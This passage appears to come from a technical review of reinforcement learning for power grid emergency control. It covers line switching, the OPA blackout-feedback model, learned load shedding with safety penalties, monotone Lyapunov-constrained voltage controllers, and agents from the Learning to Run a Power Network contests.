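Sami and colleagues use direct-current (DC) power flow, an approximation that makes the calculations fast and always solvable. It treats voltage as the same everywhere and ignores reactive power, so it cannot represent an overvoltage cascade such as the Iberian blackout. It also omits a side effect of switching off a line. The line's current moves to other lines, which then absorb more reactive power, and on a heavily loaded grid this can further lower a voltage that is already low. An agent trained on DC power flow never observes this effect and is not penalised for it.

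Meng and colleagues use the full alternating-current equations and include voltages in the state, but in the cascades they describe, lines trip because they carry too much power. Zhou and colleagues also trip lines only for overload. Neither simulator models the protection that disconnects a plant when its voltage is too high.

It also matters which lines fail first. Sami and colleagues picked two lines at random, but real outages often cluster. Zhou and colleagues chose many of their initial outages from patterns that are unusually common in historical records, such as the failure of several lines that meet at one bus.

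A more serious problem is that the test cascades are all large and nearly the same size. Without control, every one of Sami and colleagues' 100 test cases on the 118-bus grid lost between 97 and 108 lines, more than half the grid. In real grids, most disturbances stop early and a few grow very large. The tests therefore show how an agent handles a collapse that is already certain, but provide little evidence about whether it would leave a minor disturbance alone or stop the rare one that is about to become a collapse.

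A simulator's rules can produce a particular pattern of blackout sizes by themselves. Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020) found in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model* that the spare capacity of lines and the rules for tripping them affect whether blackout sizes follow a power law or fall into two groups, very small and very large. The measured benefit of an agent that switches off lines may also depend on how the simulator sets line capacity and tripping rules.

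None of the three studies trains its agent specifically to avoid the largest cascades. Zhou and colleagues plot the whole distribution of outcomes, which is more informative than a mean, but their 1,000 cascades include few of the worst cases. Sami and colleagues report the worst of 100 cases, a single cascade for each policy and grid.

### Why preventing small blackouts might cause large ones

All three studies also treat the grid as fixed, though real grids change in response to blackouts. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues argue in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (2007) that these changes can undo the benefit of better control. They use the OPA model, named after Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the research centre PSERC and the University of Alaska.

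OPA has a fast part and a slow part. In the fast part, lines fail at random, the model redistributes generation to meet demand, and any line that becomes overloaded may trip. This repeats until no more lines fail. In the slow part, demand grows by about 2 per cent a year, and after each blackout engineers increase the capacity of the lines involved. When the grid has plenty of spare capacity, blackouts and upgrades are rare, so growing demand uses up that capacity until more frequent blackouts lead to enough upgrades to restore it. In one run, these effects balanced with average line loading at about 70 per cent. At that balance, the model produces blackout sizes that follow a power law, similar to those in North American records.

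Dobson and colleagues then simulated better operators on the 118-bus grid by preventing overloaded lines from tripping whenever fewer than ten were overloaded. Small outages became rarer, but once the grid had settled into its new balance, large outages were more frequent than before.

The explanation is that small blackouts had been prompting upgrades. Without those upgrades, a grid with lines at 70 per cent of their limits on average would reach 85 per cent after ten years of 2 per cent annual growth in demand. The grid would then have little spare capacity anywhere when the next disturbance too large for the operators came. Dobson and colleagues compare this to forest management, where putting out every small fire lets brush build up and fuel a huge one.

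A line-switching agent is meant to do much the same job as those improved operators. If it handles small overloads well but fails in large ones, the argument applies to it directly. An agent that worked equally well at every scale might avoid the problem, and Dobson and colleagues think some measures might reduce blackouts of all sizes by the same fraction.

### Whether real grids behave this way

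The idea was unpopular with engineers at first. Fairley (2013), in *Blackouts Ahead on Our Unruly Power Grids*, recalls a "firestorm of protest" after his 2004 magazine article on it. By 2013 the theory had gained acceptance, and Dobson's group had matched the model to data from the grid of western North America. Fairley notes that such a match does not prove the mechanism. Dobson and colleagues say it is an open question how close real grids are to the balance in their model.

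*Scale-free cascading failures* (2024) finds too little statistical evidence that real grids organise themselves in this way. Nesti and colleagues argue that the heavy tail comes from city sizes. If they are right, extra line capacity would make big blackouts only modestly rarer. They therefore suggest spending on local generation and storage to carry customers through an outage. Their explanation also weakens the case for OPA, since a power law would no longer be evidence of its feedback. That feedback could still occur whatever causes the heavy tail, with companies postponing upgrades because a new controller was keeping the grid out of trouble.

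Carreras, one of OPA's developers, offers another reply with Tchawou Tchuisseu and colleagues in *Effects of demand control on the complex dynamics of electric power system blackouts* (2020). They added random bursts of demand to the model, which made blackouts more frequent, and then let appliances postpone the bursts when total demand was high. For moderate bursts, this brought the frequency of blackouts back to about its original level. Medium-sized blackouts became somewhat more common, but the largest did not. They attribute the success to moving demand into hours when the grid had spare capacity, which the controls they had studied earlier could not do. A line-switching agent cannot do this either, because it only moves power to other lines at the same moment.

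The same paper describes how control can reduce small disturbances while increasing the risk of large ones, even without slow feedback. In earlier work, appliances postponed their tasks whenever grid frequency left a set range. Small and medium frequency swings shrank, but large ones became more likely because many postponed tasks resumed together. Letting the appliances coordinate almost eliminated the large swings.

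Results from simpler mathematical models are also mixed. In a sandpile model, grains fall on the sites of a network, and a site with too many grains topples onto its neighbours, sometimes starting an avalanche. *Controlling Self-Organizing Dynamics on Networks Using Models that Self-Organize* (2013) reports that avoiding avalanches works best in the short term but leads to rare, massive ones, while frequently triggering them limits the large ones.

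de Jongh, Járai and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling avalanche sizes in the Abelian sandpile model*, instead let a controller remove one grain, at a cost, before each new grain falls. They prove which policies give the lowest long-run average of avalanche size plus cost. For a row of nine sites, if removing a grain costs less than one toppling, the controller should always remove one when it can. As the cost rises, it should confine itself to the middle seven sites, then five, three and one, and above a cost of 12.5 topplings it should never intervene. Lasting control can therefore pay even in a system that keeps refilling. But removing grains resembles reducing demand more than cutting lines, and a lower average does not guarantee fewer extreme avalanches.

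No known RL study has tested the argument of Dobson and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues mention OPA's two timescales and say that their application needs only the fast one. A test would place a trained agent inside the fast part of OPA, run the model through decades of growth and upgrades, and compare the frequency of large blackouts with and without the agent. The agent would also have to be retrained periodically as the grid changed.

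The rule for deciding when to upgrade lines would deserve as much attention as the agent. Dobson and colleagues observe that real engineers also respond to near misses, though less strongly than to blackouts. If a grid company logged each successful intervention by the agent as a near miss and reinforced the lines involved, the agent could prevent small blackouts without removing the prompt for upgrades.

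## Learned load shedding and voltage control in grid emergencies

Overloaded lines usually trip minutes apart, but after a fault pulls the voltage down, a grid may have only a second or two to recover. Control that fast has to be automatic, and today it mostly follows rules written in advance. Researchers have used machine learning to train controllers for two tasks, cutting off some customers to restore the voltage and adjusting reactive power to keep it within limits.

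### Why the voltage stays down

A short circuit lowers the voltage around it until protection clears the fault, usually within a fraction of a second. The voltage should then recover almost at once, but a deep enough dip stalls air-conditioner motors. A stalled motor draws several times its normal current, which holds the voltage down and can stall other motors nearby. *Efficient Learning of Voltage Control Strategies via Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this as fault-induced delayed voltage recovery, in which voltage stays far below normal for several seconds after the fault has gone. Several American utilities have experienced it. Retries can similarly keep an online service overloaded after the original cause has gone.

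Disconnecting customers raises the voltage. This made matters worse in Spain, where voltage was already too high, but it helps when voltage is too low. Undervoltage relays drop a preset block of load at a substation when the local voltage falls below a threshold, then drop further blocks if it stays low. Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems*, point out that these relays are fast but do not coordinate between substations, so they cut more load than necessary.

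Suppose the voltage near some stalled motors has to rise by 6 percentage points. Each 10 MW of load cut at the nearest substation raises it by 1 point, and each 10 MW cut at the next substation raises it by only 0.2. If relays at both substations drop blocks of 30 MW, each round adds 3.6 points, so it takes two rounds, which disconnect customers using 120 MW. A coordinated controller could achieve the required rise by cutting only 60 MW, all at the nearest substation. It could also act earlier, before more motors stall.

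Engineers also fix relay settings in advance, based on a few typical or worst-case scenarios. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this a "set-and-forget" approach. Model predictive control is more flexible. It simulates the grid a short way ahead, finds the best sequence of actions, carries out the first one and repeats. But *Scalable Voltage Control using Structure-Driven Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that it needs an accurate model and heavy computation in real time. RL does most of its computation during training, before any emergency.

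### What the load-shedding agent sees and does

In its 2019 work, Huang's group at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), an American government laboratory, trained deep Q-networks on small test grids, including one with 39 buses. The group also released an open-source platform so that other researchers could train and compare grid controllers on the same simulations.

Vu and colleagues, from the same laboratory, used the 39-bus grid with a different training method. Their agent observes the voltage at four buses and the share of load still connected at three of them. At each step it can cut up to 20 per cent of the original load at each of those three buses. It can therefore choose when, where and how much to cut, whereas a relay only checks whether its own threshold has been crossed.

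The target is a recovery standard for transmission grids. After protection clears the fault, voltage must reach 80 per cent of normal within 0.33 seconds, 90 per cent within 0.5 seconds and 95 per cent within 1.5 seconds. The reward at each moment is

r = c₁·ΣΔV − c₂·ΣΔP − c₃·u,

where ΔV is zero for a bus that meets the standard and negative for one that falls short, ΔP is the load cut at a bus, and u penalises attempts to cut load that has already gone. If any voltage is still below 95 per cent four seconds after the fault has cleared, the reward is −1,000 instead. The weights c₁ and c₂ set how much load the agent should give up for a faster recovery.

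Training used augmented random search, which nudges the network's weights in random directions, simulates the results and moves the weights in the directions that scored best. The agent trained on nine scenarios, which combined three fault locations with fault durations of 0, 0.15 and 0.28 seconds. The three scenarios with a duration of 0 had no fault, so the agent could learn when to leave customers connected.

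*Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yue and Wang, 2021) reports case studies in which a learned controller was quicker and more effective than a traditional undervoltage relay. More recent agents also take the grid's layout as an input. Sami and colleagues cite one that combines a graph neural network with Q-learning and adapts better when the grid changes.

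### HADREC and a utility's own data

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) then tried to scale the method up in its HADREC project, which ran from August 2019 to November 2022 with Google, the software company V&R Energy and PacifiCorp, a utility in the western United States. The project's final report, *High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control* (2023), describes tests on a synthetic 2,000-bus model of Texas and then on a real-world system of 20,000 buses. PacifiCorp supplied 30 planning cases and 1,008 snapshots from its control-room software.

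The team also built a hybrid that uses the learned controller when it is more reliable in the current conditions and falls back on written rules otherwise. They tested the hybrid on 110 operating cases of the Texas model, including 20 extreme faults, and later on the 20,000-bus system.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory reports that, on PacifiCorp's models and data, the response was about 20 per cent faster than that of today's industrial application and "tripped generator output" improved by 70 per cent, which presumably means that less generation was disconnected. The second figure is the closest the project came to measuring a cascade. A grid that loses fewer generators is better able to survive the next failure, but the figure does not show whether fewer failures followed.

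The project has used a utility's model and data in testing, but its milestones include no live trial. The final system test, in August 2022, ran the algorithm on control-room data and on estimates of the grid's state from V&R's software. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2021) presented HADREC as a decision-support tool for operators, which would make it advisory. Advice could help in emergencies that develop over minutes, such as the 2011 blackout in the American Southwest, when operators had 11 minutes and could not work out the causes in time. It would be too slow to meet a recovery limit of half a second.

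### Putting a price on breaking the limit

An agent trained on reward alone can accept a slow recovery in one scenario if it saves enough load in others. Safe RL adds an explicit limit to the training. Vu and colleagues define a safety function f that is positive when every voltage is within its limits. Between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds after the fault has cleared,

f = 0.3² − max(V − 1.2)²,

where V is voltage as a fraction of normal and the maximum is over all buses. This is positive if every voltage lies between 0.9 and 1.5. Training then maximises the average of r + λf, where λ is the price of breaking the limit. After each round, the algorithm doubles λ if any simulation broke the limit and halves it otherwise.

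Vu and colleagues compared agents trained with and without this term on a 0.15-second fault included in both agents' training. All four monitored buses recovered in time with the safe agent, which was trained with the term, while three missed the 90 per cent target and two missed the 95 per cent target with the other agent. The safe agent also did better on a fault at a bus where neither agent had been trained on faults. The researchers show results for only these two faults, so we can't tell from them how often the safe agent would break the limit.

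The method does not rule out violations, because the underlying constraint applies only to the average of f. If the lowest voltage is 0.95 in one simulation and 0.88 in another, f is 0.0275 in the first and −0.0124 in the second. The average is positive even though the second simulation breaks the limit. Doubling λ after any violation is stricter than constraining the average, but it still only increases the penalty for violations.

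The function is also highest when voltage is 20 per cent above normal, so the agent can raise its safety score by cutting load after the voltage has recovered. That level is well above the voltage at which power plants in Spain could disconnect. An agent could therefore stay within the safety limit and still push voltage high enough to trip generators, turning a low-voltage emergency into a high-voltage one. A lower ceiling, set to match the trip settings of nearby plants, would fix this.

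*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) classifies methods that use a penalty weight like λ as soft limits on a running total, and runtime shields and Lyapunov functions as hard limits that apply at every instant.

### A quantity that must fall at every step

*SAVER* (2021) calls the lack of formal guarantees a major obstacle to using RL on real grids, because breaking a safety limit can lead to voltage collapse and cascading failure. A Lyapunov function can supply such a guarantee. It assigns a number to each state of a system, positive everywhere except at the desired state. If the number falls at every step, whatever the starting point, the system cannot diverge or oscillate forever.

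Shi, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Voltage Control*, applied this idea to inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to a local grid and can also supply or absorb reactive power. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Real-Time Voltage Control*, extended it to controllers that act at fixed intervals. With a single bus, their model is

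v(t+1) = v(t) − ΔT·X·g(v(t)),

where v is the voltage, ΔT the time between actions, X the change in voltage per unit of reactive power, and g(v) the rate at which the controller reduces reactive power. The neural network computes g. The Lyapunov function is the squared size of the next voltage change, divided by X:

L(v) = ΔT²·X·g(v)².

Let s be the average slope of g between the old voltage and the new one. Then g at the new voltage equals (1 − s·ΔT·X) times g at the old one. So L falls whenever

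0 < s < 2/(ΔT·X).

The left-hand side requires a monotone response, meaning that the controller must push the voltage down harder as it rises. The right-hand side limits how much the controller can overcorrect. With many buses, X becomes a matrix and the condition becomes 0 ≺ ∂g/∂v ≺ (2/ΔT)·X⁻¹, where A ≺ B means that B − A is positive definite, the matrix equivalent of a positive number.

Suppose 1 megavar (Mvar, a unit of reactive power) changes the voltage by 2 percentage points, the controller acts once a second, and the voltage starts 4 points above target. The slope must then stay below 1 Mvar per second for each point of error. The table shows three controllers with constant slopes.

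| Slope of g | Voltage error each second, in points | L |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4, 2, 1, 0.5 | 2, 0.5, 0.13, 0.03 |
| 0.75 | 4, −2, 1, −0.5 | 18, 4.5, 1.1, 0.3 |
| 1.25 | 4, −6, 9, −13.5 | 50, 113, 253, 570 |

The second controller overshoots but settles. The third corrects so hard that each error is larger than the last.

A learned controller's slope can vary within the bounds, so it might respond gently to small errors and sharply to large ones. Without the monotone condition, a network trained mostly on errors below 6 points might have a response that grows until the error reaches 6 points and then shrinks to zero at 8, leaving a voltage 8 points too high uncorrected.

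Feng and colleagues build the monotonicity condition into the network. Its response is a chain of straight segments, and they set the weights so that every segment slopes upwards, even as training changes the slopes and the points where the segments meet. The response is therefore monotone during and after training, and nobody has to verify this in the finished network.

### How often unconstrained agents failed

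Feng and colleagues tested their monotone controller on four versions of two standard local grids, with 500 scenarios for each. Voltages started 5 to 15 per cent away from normal, and the controllers had to bring every controlled bus back to within 5 per cent. The controllers they compared it with included standard RL without the monotone condition and a linear controller with its slope tuned by RL. The monotone controller succeeded in every scenario.

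| Test grid | Scenarios where standard RL failed | Mean steps to recover: linear | Monotone RL | Standard RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 buses, single-phase | about 4% | 5.3 | 4.5 | 6.6 |
| 123 buses, single-phase | about 63% | 41.3 | 32.4 | 73.9 |
| 13 buses, three-phase | 66% | 19.8 | 14.6 | 73.3 |
| 123 buses, three-phase | 57% | 18.2 | 12.7 | 59.8 |

When standard RL succeeded, it was faster than the monotone controller. It needed only 5.4 steps on the three-phase 13-bus grid, although the scenarios where it succeeded may have been the easier ones. Feng and colleagues see this as a trade-off, since a neural network without the monotone constraint can respond better but can also fail.

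On the single-phase 13-bus grid, they also compared their controller with model predictive control. The two recovered almost equally fast, in 4.5 and 4.6 steps, and the learned controller used 11 per cent less reactive power. They differed more in computing time, with the learned controller taking 0.37 milliseconds per decision and the predictive controller 450. The predictive controller planned with a simplified linear model of the grid, while the learned one had trained on the full equations, so giving the predictive controller a better model might have closed the gap in performance.

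Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, found a similar condition for frequency. If each inverter's response rises steadily with the frequency error and is zero when there is no error, the grid returns to a stable state. On a 39-bus grid, a controller that met this condition averaged about 11 per cent lower than the best linear one on the measure being minimised. They also trained a network without the condition. Its training score levelled off normally, giving no reason to reject it, but in use it caused large oscillations. Each training run covered only two simulated seconds, so a slowly growing oscillation would have had little effect on the score.

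### What the guarantee assumes

The proof by Feng and colleagues applies to a linear model of a local grid without loops, in which only the reactive power from the inverters changes during recovery. It covers only buses that have a controller. The simulations used the full nonlinear equations, so their evidence is statistical. They had no failures in 500 scenarios, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6 per cent.

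The proof assumes that the controller acts on the current voltage, without delay. In the one-bus example, if each measurement is one second old, the highest safe slope falls from 1 to 0.5. The controller with a slope of 0.75, which was stable without the delay, then produces errors of 4, −2, −8, −5, 7 and 14.5 points. Real inverters act thousands of times a second, which gives a much larger stability margin, but a controller with this slope would still become unstable with a delay of just over a second.

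**Saturation.** An inverter can supply or absorb only a limited amount of reactive power. In the example, correcting an error of 4 points takes 2 Mvar. If the inverter has only 1.5 Mvar left, the voltage stays 1 point too high whatever the network computes. The proof excludes this case by assuming that the response can grow without limit. *DiffOP* (2024) describes a later version of the monotone controller that accounts for limited capacity. Limits are less of a problem in the proof by Cui and colleagues, because generators and some loads also resist changes in frequency. The grid must still have a balanced state to return to.

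X changes when a line opens and power reaches a bus by a longer route. If it doubles from 2 to 4 in the example, the highest safe slope again falls to 0.5. The controller with a slope of 0.75 then turns an error of 4 points into −8 and then 16. The monotone half of the condition does not depend on X, so a controller with a gentle enough slope remains stable. *Online learning for robust voltage control under uncertain grid topology* (2023) addresses the case where the controller does not know the layout. For frequency, the guarantee by Cui and colleagues holds for most layouts, but it assumes that voltages stay at their normal level, which they do not in a voltage emergency.

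Recent work relaxes some of these restrictions. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) lets neighbouring controllers share measurements and requires the controllers to be monotone only as a group, which leaves more freedom to improve performance. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) applies stability constraints to small local grids and trains a neural network to imitate another controller instead of using RL.

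Stalled motors are harder to include. The model used by Feng and colleagues assumes that the effect of customers' demand on voltage stays constant during recovery. When motors stall, that effect depends on the voltage itself and can change within a fraction of a second. An agent that sheds too much load also cannot reconnect customers quickly enough to correct the error. The proof for the monotone controllers therefore does not cover this emergency. Vu and colleagues trained their load-shedding agent for it, but the only evidence supporting that agent comes from simulations.

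## Agents that reroute power in the Learning to Run a Power Network contests

Operators can use the minutes before an overloaded line trips to reroute power, which costs far less than paying power stations to change their output. In 2019 the French transmission system operator, RTE, began the Learning to Run a Power Network contests to find out whether reinforcement learning could help. Entrants train and test their agents in a simulator, as *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) describes.

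### A grid in five-minute steps

The simulator, Grid2Op, advances in five-minute steps. At each step the agent observes the load on every line, the generators' output, customers' demand and the grid's layout, and can then act. A line that stays above its limit for three steps in a row disconnects and must stay out of service for at least ten more. An overload that the agent fails to clear can therefore start a cascade.

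The agent's main action is to reconfigure a substation. Lines, generators and customers connect to metal bars inside the substation, usually all to the same one, so power can pass freely between them. Moving some of the connections to a second bar splits the substation into two nodes and forces power onto other routes. This keeps every line in service, whereas the line-switching agents described earlier had to disconnect one.

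The number of possible arrangements grows quickly. For a substation with n connections, of which k are generators or customers, van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, give it as

2^(n−1) − (2^k − 1).

The first term counts the ways to divide the connections between two identical bars, and the second subtracts those that leave generators or customers on a bar with no line. A substation with four lines, one generator and one group of customers therefore has 32 − 3 = 29 arrangements, and each further line roughly doubles the number. The grid used in several contests has 36 substations and about 67,000 arrangements, nearly 98 per cent of them at a single hub.

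### What survival measures

*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the scoring of one of the 2020 contests. Each agent ran the grid for 24 separate weeks. Each week scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for lasting as long as an agent that does nothing, 80 for reaching the end, and up to 100 for also keeping costs low. No entrant earned any of the 20 points for low costs.

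A simulated week ends early as soon as any customers lose their supply. To finish the week, the agent has to stop overloads before they spread that far, so a high score means fewer cascades that reach customers. But because the simulation stops at the first loss, it cannot show whether the outage would have stayed in one town or spread across the grid. An agent could therefore score well by postponing blackouts, even if it also made them larger.

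Grid2Op also handles voltage and the balance between supply and demand automatically, so an agent never faces an overvoltage cascade like the one in Spain.

### An opponent that cuts lines

The first contest, in 2019, used a grid of 14 substations and 20 lines. Its organisers concluded in *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) that agents could control a grid in real time by rerouting power, but were still far from doing so optimally. The 2020 contest used a larger grid, with 59 lines and 22 generators, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022).

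The second contest of 2020 attracted over 300 participants and had two tracks. The adaptability track used a grid with 118 substations and varied the share of renewable energy. In each week with 17 or 22 per cent renewables, at least one agent survived, but in seven weeks with 27 or 32 per cent, every agent failed. In the robustness track, an opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks, scoring 59.26 for robustness and 51.06 for adaptability.

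Marot and colleagues also compared agents from the two 2020 contests, the first of which had no opponent.

| Agent | Trained with an opponent | Score without opponent | Score with opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, second contest | Yes | 71.21 | 61.05 |
| Huawei, second contest | Yes | 63.97 | 52.42 |
| Third-placed team, second contest | Yes | 73.73 | 45.00 |
| Baidu, first contest | No | 58.21 | 19.10 |
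| Rule that only reconnects lines | No training | 25.75 | 10.76 |

Baidu's earlier agent lost two thirds of its score when lines began to fail unexpectedly, while its later one lost only a seventh. Training against the opponent probably explains much of the difference, but Baidu had also changed its training method.

At six in the morning during one December week, the opponent cut a high-voltage line that supplied much of the north-east of the grid. Over the next four hours the later agent took 20 actions, including sequences of three to five that Marot and colleagues consider too complex for human operators to work out. It was the only agent to survive this attack, but it failed after a subsequent one that they thought a human could probably have handled. They concluded that such an agent would make a better assistant than an autonomous controller.

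### Inside a prize-winning agent

Huawei's agent came second in the robustness track, and an extended version of its design won the 2023 contest. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues, 2023) describes how the designers built the original agent in four stages, each with its own program.

1. The Teacher runs the simulator until a line passes 92.5 per cent of its limit. It then simulates all 66,918 reconfigurations, carries out the one that most reduces the load on the worst line, and records it. After many runs, the designers kept the 208 actions that appeared most often. Of these, 62 came from runs in which the Teacher deliberately disconnected important lines.
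2. The Tutor is a complete rule-based agent. It does nothing while every line is below 90 per cent of its limit, apart from reconnecting lines. Above that level, it simulates the 208 actions and takes the best one. It scored 44.69.
3. The Junior is a neural network that learns to imitate the Tutor. It picks the same action only about 37 per cent of the time, but the Tutor's choice is among its top 20 in 92 per cent of cases.
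4. The Senior starts as a copy of the Junior and continues training with PPO, the RL algorithm introduced earlier. In use, it ranks the actions, and the program simulates them in that order until it finds a suitable one. This version scored 52.42.

Imitation gives RL a sensible starting point, much as the do-nothing policy did for Zhou's line-switching agent. Waiting for a line to approach its limit also helps, because the agent has fewer chances to disturb a healthy grid. Van der Sar and colleagues trained PPO agents with different thresholds on the 14-substation grid. With no opponent, agents that waited until a line reached 80 per cent of its limit completed 13 per cent of their test episodes. Completion rose to 47 per cent with a 90 per cent threshold, 79 per cent with a 95 per cent threshold, and 93 per cent with a 99 per cent threshold.

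A real operator could not wait until a line reached 99 per cent of its limit. The line could then take on almost no extra power if another failed, so the grid would probably not meet the N-1 rule. The simulator is less strict and allows 15 minutes to clear most overloads.

### When restoring a line overloads another

Most contest agents since 2020 also reconnect lines as soon as the rules allow. This usually makes the grid stronger. In tests with an opponent, van der Sar and colleagues found that their agents survived about half as long without this reconnection step. But restoring a line can also cause an overload elsewhere. This is a form of Braess's paradox. The mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that a new road can slow all traffic.

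Suppose a power station sends 100 MW to a city by two routes, one through substation X and one through substation Y. Each line can carry at most 55 MW. Two of the lines have twice the reactance (opposition to alternating current) of the others. The table shows the flows before and after an operator reconnects a line between X and Y.

| Line | Reactance | X–Y line open | X–Y line connected |
|---|---|---|---|
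| Station to X | 1 | 50 MW | 60 MW |
| X to city | 2 | 50 MW | 40 MW |
| Station to Y | 2 | 50 MW | 40 MW |
| Y to city | 1 | 50 MW | 60 MW |
| X to Y | 1 | None | 20 MW |

The sum of flow times reactance must be the same along every path from the station to the city. With the X–Y line disconnected, the two routes have equal reactance and share the power evenly. Reconnecting it creates a third path that uses both of the low-reactance lines, so they carry 60 MW each and exceed their limits. If either trips, the other route out of the station or into the city has to carry all 100 MW, and the city loses its supply.

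The grid could deliver 110 MW without the extra line, but only about 92 MW with it. In the earlier line-switching example, the operator used the same effect in reverse by disconnecting a healthy line between two stations.

An agent can avoid this mistake by simulating the reconnection first. In the experiments by van der Sar and colleagues, agents reconnected a line only if the simulation showed an improvement. Huawei's Tutor reconnected lines automatically, without this check.

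### How much the learning adds

In both tracks of the second 2020 contest, the top ten agents all simulated their actions before carrying them out. An agent that used no machine learning came second in the adaptability track. It simulated a fixed list of 200 actions and scored 49.32, less than two points behind Baidu's winning agent. Agents without machine learning also came second and third in 2022.

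Lehna and colleagues tested two improvements to Huawei's rule-based Tutor. The first was an N-1 check, in which the agent simulates each reconfiguration with the loss of each of several lines in turn, then picks the action that keeps the highest line load lowest in the worst case. For example, one action might reduce the highest load to 85 per cent but allow it to reach 120 per cent if a line then fails. Another might leave it at 92 per cent but allow only 98 per cent after a failure. The original Tutor would choose the first action, and the new version would choose the second. The other improvement was to return substations to their original layout once every line was below 80 per cent.

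They then trained an RL agent with the same 508 actions and the same rule for restoring the layout, and ran every agent on the 24 test weeks with 30 random seeds.

| Agent | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Older expert system | 26.45 | 4.52 |
| Original Tutor | 38.44 | 4.19 |
| Tutor with N-1 check | 41.88 | 4.11 |
| Tutor with N-1 check and restored layout | 48.90 | 4.67 |
| RL agent | 49.12 | 4.08 |

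The two rules raised the Tutor's score by 27 per cent, and most of the gain came from restoring the layout. Reinforcement learning added only 0.22 points, far less than the variation between seeds (p = 0.85). Given that variation, its true advantage is unlikely to exceed about 2.5 points. Lehna and colleagues conclude that success depends heavily on choosing the right set of actions.

Van der Sar and colleagues report results less favourable to RL. On the 14-substation grid without an opponent, a greedy agent that simulated each of 133 actions and took the best completed every test episode. Their basic PPO agent, which chose its reconfigurations without simulating them, completed 78.6 per cent. Combining the best design choices from their experiments raised this to 94 per cent. However, the basic PPO agent had an overloaded line in only 0.008 per cent of steps, compared with 0.014 per cent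 for the greedy agent.

Learned agents have a clearer advantage in speed. The greedy agent took about 370 milliseconds per decision, and the PPO agent took about 2. At the greedy agent's rate, simulating all of the roughly 67,000 actions on the larger grid would take about three minutes of each five-minute step, even if that grid were as quick to simulate as the smaller one. Checking each action against the loss of each line in turn would take about three hours. A trained network can pick out a few promising actions, which leaves time to check them thoroughly.

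Learning may also help an agent to plan sequences of actions. Baidu's robustness score rose by about 10 points in the last days of the contest, after the team began training its policy by evolution, which varies a network's weights at random and keeps the changes that work. Huawei's imitation network gained a similar amount from its RL stage. These gains are larger than any that Lehna and colleagues found, but the rule-based agents of the time lacked the improvements that Lehna and colleagues made.

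### Searching several moves ahead

The greedy agent looks only one step ahead, so it may reject an action that would help later. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) tested an agent that plans further ahead. It is based on AlphaZero, the program that learned to play chess and Go. An AlphaZero-style agent had already won the 2022 contest.

When a line passes 98 per cent of its limit, the agent builds a tree of possible actions and their consequences, using up to 250 simulations. At each branch it explores the action with the highest value of

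Q + c·P·√N / (1 + n),

where Q is the average reward found so far after that action, P is the probability that a neural network assigns to it, N is the number of visits to all the actions at that branch, n is the number of visits to this one, and c sets how much the agent explores. The last term is large for promising actions that the search has rarely tried. The search favours the branch in which the grid survives longest.

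Zetto and colleagues tested several versions of the AlphaZero-style agent on the 14-substation grid. The agent survived 92.83 per cent of the steps in a four-week episode when its reward combined line loads and disconnected lines, and 98.43 per cent when it received a reward of 1 for each step survived. The improved PPO agent of van der Sar and colleagues survived 91.80 per cent. These figures are averages of the best point in each of four training runs, so they somewhat overstate how well both agents usually performed. The AlphaZero-style agent needed about 40 million training steps, against about 100,000 for PPO.

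When the researchers then removed the neural network's guidance from the search, the agent survived almost as long (7,220 steps instead of 7,250) and needed less training. Zetto and colleagues suggest that the "intelligence" in this task may lie more in search and rules based on physics than in the RL policy.

They did not include the greedy agent in their comparison. It survived every step in van der Sar's tests on the same small grid without an opponent, so searching several moves ahead has not yet shown an advantage there. Searching ahead might help on a larger grid, or when lines fail without warning.

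### Forced outages and the runtime shield

All of these agents cope much worse with unexpected outages. When van der Sar and colleagues added an opponent that caused outages on the 14-substation grid, no agent completed a single four-week episode. An agent that did nothing lasted about 13 hours on average, the basic PPO agent about 32 hours, and the greedy agent about 61. Training against the opponent extended PPO's survival to about 39 hours, but with no opponent the retrained agent completed only 35.4 per cent of episodes, less than half as many as the basic PPO agent. The researchers acknowledge that the opponent may have been too harsh, because the small grid is almost impossible to run without some of its lines.

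*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) adds a runtime shield to a reinforcement learning agent. A policy trained with PPO proposes an action, and the shield simulates its effect over the next step. If any line would exceed 98 per cent of its limit, the shield blocks the action and the agent does nothing. In the full design, a higher level makes decisions about the grid's layout and a lower level carries them out.

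Malik tested three versions on the 14-substation grid with forced line outages, in episodes of at most 200 steps.

| Agent | Mean steps survived | Mean peak line load | Actions blocked per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RL | 50 | 121% | None |
| RL with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical agent with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the plain agent's survival, but peak load still averaged 114 per cent of the line limit. Malik nevertheless presents safety as a property that the shield enforces whatever the policy proposes. Blocking bad actions does not relieve a line that an outage has already overloaded, so doing nothing is not always safe. An action can also pass a one-step simulation and still leave no good options later.

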